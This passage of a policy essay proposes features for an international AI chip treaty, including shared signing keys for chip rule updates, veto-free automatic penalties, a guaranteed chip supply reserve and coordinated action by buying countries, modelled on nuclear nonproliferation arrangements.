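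A high reporting threshold would help too. The Scientific Advisory Board suggests that reporting should at first cover only large training runs. Most African countries would then have almost nothing to report, while the United States and China would file most of the reports. The two producers would have to give up some secrecy, and large hosts such as Malaysia would have to disclose what their foreign tenants were doing.

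The Board also mentions neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together for the most sensitive computing. A buyer could gain some influence by hosting one, but a great power would probably keep its most secret work at home.

### Sharing the keys

Buyers could also hold some of the keys that approve changes to the chips' rules. If every keyholder had to sign, giving keys to Brazil and India would only add two more vetoes. Requiring signatures from most keyholders would be better.

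Suppose the United States, China and seven other countries each hold one key, and an update needs six signatures. The two producers could not block an update even together, because the other seven could supply the six signatures. To impose one, they would need four others to agree. Any four keyholders could block an update.

This would require the United States and China to give up their vetoes over software in their own data centres, which is a lot to ask. The arrangement could still work if it covered only exported chips, but the producers' own chips would then escape it. Seven more governments would have to protect their keys from theft, bribery and the kind of pressure that wore down the six countries opposing India's nuclear waiver.

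### Penalties without a veto

Removing the veto would not be enough if buyers abstained rather than offend a powerful partner, as many governments have at the OPCW.

Those abstentions would help enforce the treaty if it had an automatic penalty, modelled on snapback, that only a majority of all members could stop. Suppose a treaty has 150 members, of which 40 want to penalise a producer, 25 oppose the penalty and 85 abstain. If the penalty needs two thirds of the votes cast, it fails, because 40 out of 65 is only 62 per cent. If it is automatic, it goes ahead, because its opponents need 76 votes to stop it and have 25.

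Producers would give up their protection against unfavourable findings, and buyers could no longer stay out of disputes. Inspectors would become far more powerful, so an accused state would need a quick hearing before independent judges. A producer could still ignore a small penalty. Adding the loss of contracts in member countries would strengthen the threat, but it would also cost buyers money.

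### A guaranteed supply

A buyer that follows the rules should not lose its chips because the US government changes its mind about a trade deal. The nuclear field partly addresses this problem through a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan. A member that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve if inspectors have no outstanding complaint against that member. Donors paid for the reserve, so poor countries did not have to fund it.

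Unlike uranium, chips soon go out of date. CSIS calculated that the Diffusion Framework's allowance of 50,000 H100 chips for each middle-tier country equaled only about 13,200 of the GB300 chips that Nvidia was about to release. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip stored for four years would have less than a quarter of the performance of a new one.

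A better reserve would combine computing time in several countries' data centres with a right to buy a share of new production. The United States would have to promise in advance to license those sales, giving up some of the leverage it now uses in trade talks. China would have to make the same promise about its chips and rare earths. In return, each could argue more strongly that a buyer that tampered had no excuse. Congress would probably want an exception for national security, and a broad one would make the guarantee worthless.

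A supplier can also give too much away, as Saudi Arabia's nuclear agreement shows. The Express Tribune's *'KSA mulls granting more powers to IAEA'* reports that Saudi Arabia and the IAEA are working on something close to the Additional Protocol on some points, but Washington had already promised its cooperation without requiring the protocol. Under a chip treaty, the right to supply should start only after inspections have begun.

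### Buyers acting together

A single buyer has little influence, but several together might have enough to demand these remedies. CSIS warned that the middle-tier countries might respond to American controls with a "Third Way", in which they would share less advanced AI technology to depend less on the United States. The November 2026 licensing rule has since given Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries a common complaint.

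Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear inspections are an encouraging precedent, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted them in place of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Chip buyers could set up their own regional inspectorate and offer it to both Washington and Beijing. They could also agree to stop buying from any producer caught tampering, much as some WTO members agreed to use substitute arbitrators when the organization's appeals body stopped functioning.

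Each country would have to give up the chance of a better private deal. The UAE did well by negotiating alone, and Singapore signed the San Francisco pact despite the new licensing rule. A boycott would also most hurt countries that could not switch suppliers, so members would need to share computing with them while it lasted. The EU could contribute a lot because it has money, a large market and ASML's lithography machines, but it has often been reluctant to confront Washington over security.

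Buyers would have the most leverage before they signed. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, as part of a bargain that included a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Thirty-one years later Egypt is still asking the nuclear powers to carry out that resolution, but it can no longer withhold its support for an extension. A chip treaty could instead have the producers' privileges expire every five years unless a majority of buyers agreed to renew them. Inspections would continue whatever the buyers decided.
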